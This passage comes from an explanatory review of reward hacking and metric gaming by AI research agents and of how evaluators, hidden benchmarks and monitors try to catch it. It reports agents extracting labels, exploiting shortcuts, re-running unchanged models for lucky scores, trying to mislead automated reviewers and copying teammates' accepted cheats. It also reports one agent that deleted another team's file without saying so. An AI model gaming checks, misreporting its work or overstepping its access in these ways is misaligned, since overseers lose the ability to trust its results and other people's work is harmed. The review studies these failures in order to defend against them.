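The researchers acknowledge that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test set into a validation set. Some agents trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random seeds, kept the best scorer and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, much as Zheng had described for leaderboards. They did this only for the five items they were least sure about. On a 1,000-item test, five corrected answers would add at most half a percentage point of accuracy, so label extraction on that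 scale cannot explain the jump from 0.23 to 0.97.

The shortcuts on the mathematics and coding datasets were more serious. Agents discovered that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the right one. For coding, they ran the programs to see which worked, or inferred which model had written each program and how reliable that model was. A student can get a high PGR with these shortcuts without using the teacher or its own knowledge. None of the researchers had predicted them, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

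The testbed included separate items meant to differ from the training data, such as harder coding problems. High-scoring shortcuts on mathematics and coding also worked on these items, because the same patterns appeared in both sets. Checking for test-set overfitting therefore did not reveal the metric gaming.

The researchers had used the preference dataset for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit. To test whether the methods were any good, they applied two of them to mathematics and coding, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods. The best one worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried a method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production software. It had scored 0.78 on a preference dataset, but here it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn a strong enough signal from the larger model,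 so this single trial doesn't prove that the method fails at scale, but it does show that a high PGR was not enough to predict a useful gain.

### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built more protection into the scoring. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small open models out of ten failures, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

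Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which drops sharply if a method neglects any one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

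The agents knew the benchmarks' names but could not see their test items, and they did not know that each failure had another, hidden benchmark. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they no longer treated it as an independent test and ran another, Petri, which uses simulated conversations to try to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

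This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour and not merely learned the tests. Petri results also improved as the optimized scores rose, so the agents had apparently not passed a peak like the one Gao and colleagues measured. But these comparisons were with an untrained model, so they show only that at least part of the gain was real.

When agents optimized only a single benchmark, the result did not generalize. Using several benchmarks that each tested for the failure in a different way seems to have been an important part of preventing this. Even then, a good benchmark score did not guarantee a good audit result. In a side experiment, the researchers accepted only unusually novel methods, which matched or beat the usual ones on the optimized score. On the Petri audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery.

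The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the human ideas on all seven failures for which people proposed any. Chen and colleagues point out that the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and that each agent score was the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods had independent errors of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high.

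In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri as the score. The best of more than 50 attempts reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because this experiment optimized for the Petri score, the 65% is less trustworthy than the small models' Petri results, which nobody had optimized for.

### Lucky re-runs and copied tricks

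After the runs, Chen and colleagues used a model to search the agents' actions and reasoning for cheating, and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which also describes entering identical variants on Arena. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the automated reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only a lucky re-run reached the top three of any leaderboard, and none of the 39 became a reported method.

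The low rate may not last when more agents share their work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, removing the shared forum reduced the share of the gap closed for flattery from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each condition was run only once. Sharing work can also spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

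Catching the cheat did not undo the effect, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no shared history, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Sharing methods helps agents as it helps CASP teams, but the agents' record may need a filter that removes rejected tricks before other agents can read them.

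### Cheating rates

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often different models cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 20 models for reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks without doing what the task was for. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

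| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Small differences near the top of the table therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance.

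Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This protects against models memorizing the scenarios, but a developer could still train a model to avoid the types of cheating the tracker counts. Such training might make the model more honest in general, or only in situations like the tracker's.

Cheating rates also depend on the task and on who measures them. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, examined cyber security tests in which models sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching for published solutions. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI treats such figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cases. OpenAI's models cheated more often than Anthropic's in AISI's tests and less often in Gray Swan's, but the two sets of tests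 used different models and tasks.

Planting shortcuts can reduce reliance on a monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to ordinary computer tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a more reliable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, although an agent could still find one that nobody planted.

### Judging research proposals

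Some supervision has no mechanical check. For example, a person deciding which safety research to pursue has to judge proposals before anyone has carried them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this by comparing their choices with those of experienced researchers.

A language model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them individually from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Discussing the scores and keeping only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident in raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with estimated agreement of 77%.

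The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, with a standard error of about five points. Guessing would give 50%. If 20 models had guessed independently at random, the best would have scored about 60% on average, so the top score alone is weak evidence of skill. Fable scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which is harder to explain by luck.

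A larger test would reduce the noise, but it would still treat the researchers' preferences as the correct answers, so a model could score 100% by sharing their mistakes. The selection also leaves out proposals on which experts disagree, where better judgment might be most valuable. Developers who trained models to raise this score would be training them to predict this group's opinions.

### Which competition practices carry over

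Using fresh test items is the easiest practice to copy. Researchers can write new questions for a sandwiching experiment or hold back an entire dataset until the agents have finished. Wen and colleagues recommend optimizing on several datasets and testing on entirely new ones, because the shortcuts in their study still worked on new items from similar sources. Like other hidden tests, these datasets become less reliable with repeated use.

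Limiting feedback works less well against agents than against people. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser caps, the agents used their submissions more carefully. Returning less information per submission may be more practical, since Bertran and colleagues' agents did just as well when they learned only whether they had beaten their previous best. Chen and colleagues used an evaluator that returned a separate result for every benchmark, which helps agents diagnose problems but also gives them more to overfit to.

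Adding a second metric is useful here too, but if language models grade both the main test and the audit, they may share mistakes, as COMET and its relatives did. Someone also has to act on the extra metrics. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an agent beat a baseline that had taken engineers four weeks. It focused less narrowly on the main score when it was shown additional metrics and people checked the results between runs. But it never evaluated whether that score was the right one, and its instructions did not authorize it to change the score.

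Experts can also inspect AI work on any task they still understand. Inspection can reveal faults that a score doesn't measure. In 2018, for example, CASP's assessors found distorted bonds in highly ranked models. Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper explaining its method before it saw the result, so that a person could follow what it had tried. A separate check compared the paper with the code. This resembles CASP's rule on describing methods, but agents produce so many methods that people can read only a selection closely. Inspection also becomes less reliable as the work moves beyond what the experts could do themselves.

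Delayed answers are the hardest to carry over. They suit forecasts and programs whose faults will show up in use, and they can even help test research judgment. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with papers from 2026. No model could have copied papers that did not yet exist. However, the later papers show what researchers chose to work on, which may not have been the best choice. A model that spotted an important neglected idea would lose points for it. Still, when experts reviewed the proposals blind, those that matched no human paper did worst.

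For much of the work that scalable oversight is meant to cover, there may never be even an imperfect answer to check the results against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes two ways a programme of automated safety research could fail without sabotage. The researchers might know they have found no solution, or they might accept convincing work containing errors that neither people nor agents have noticed. A CASP team that makes the second kind of mistake finds out when the laboratory releases the structure, but researchers supervising a system beyond their own expertise might find out only after relying on it.
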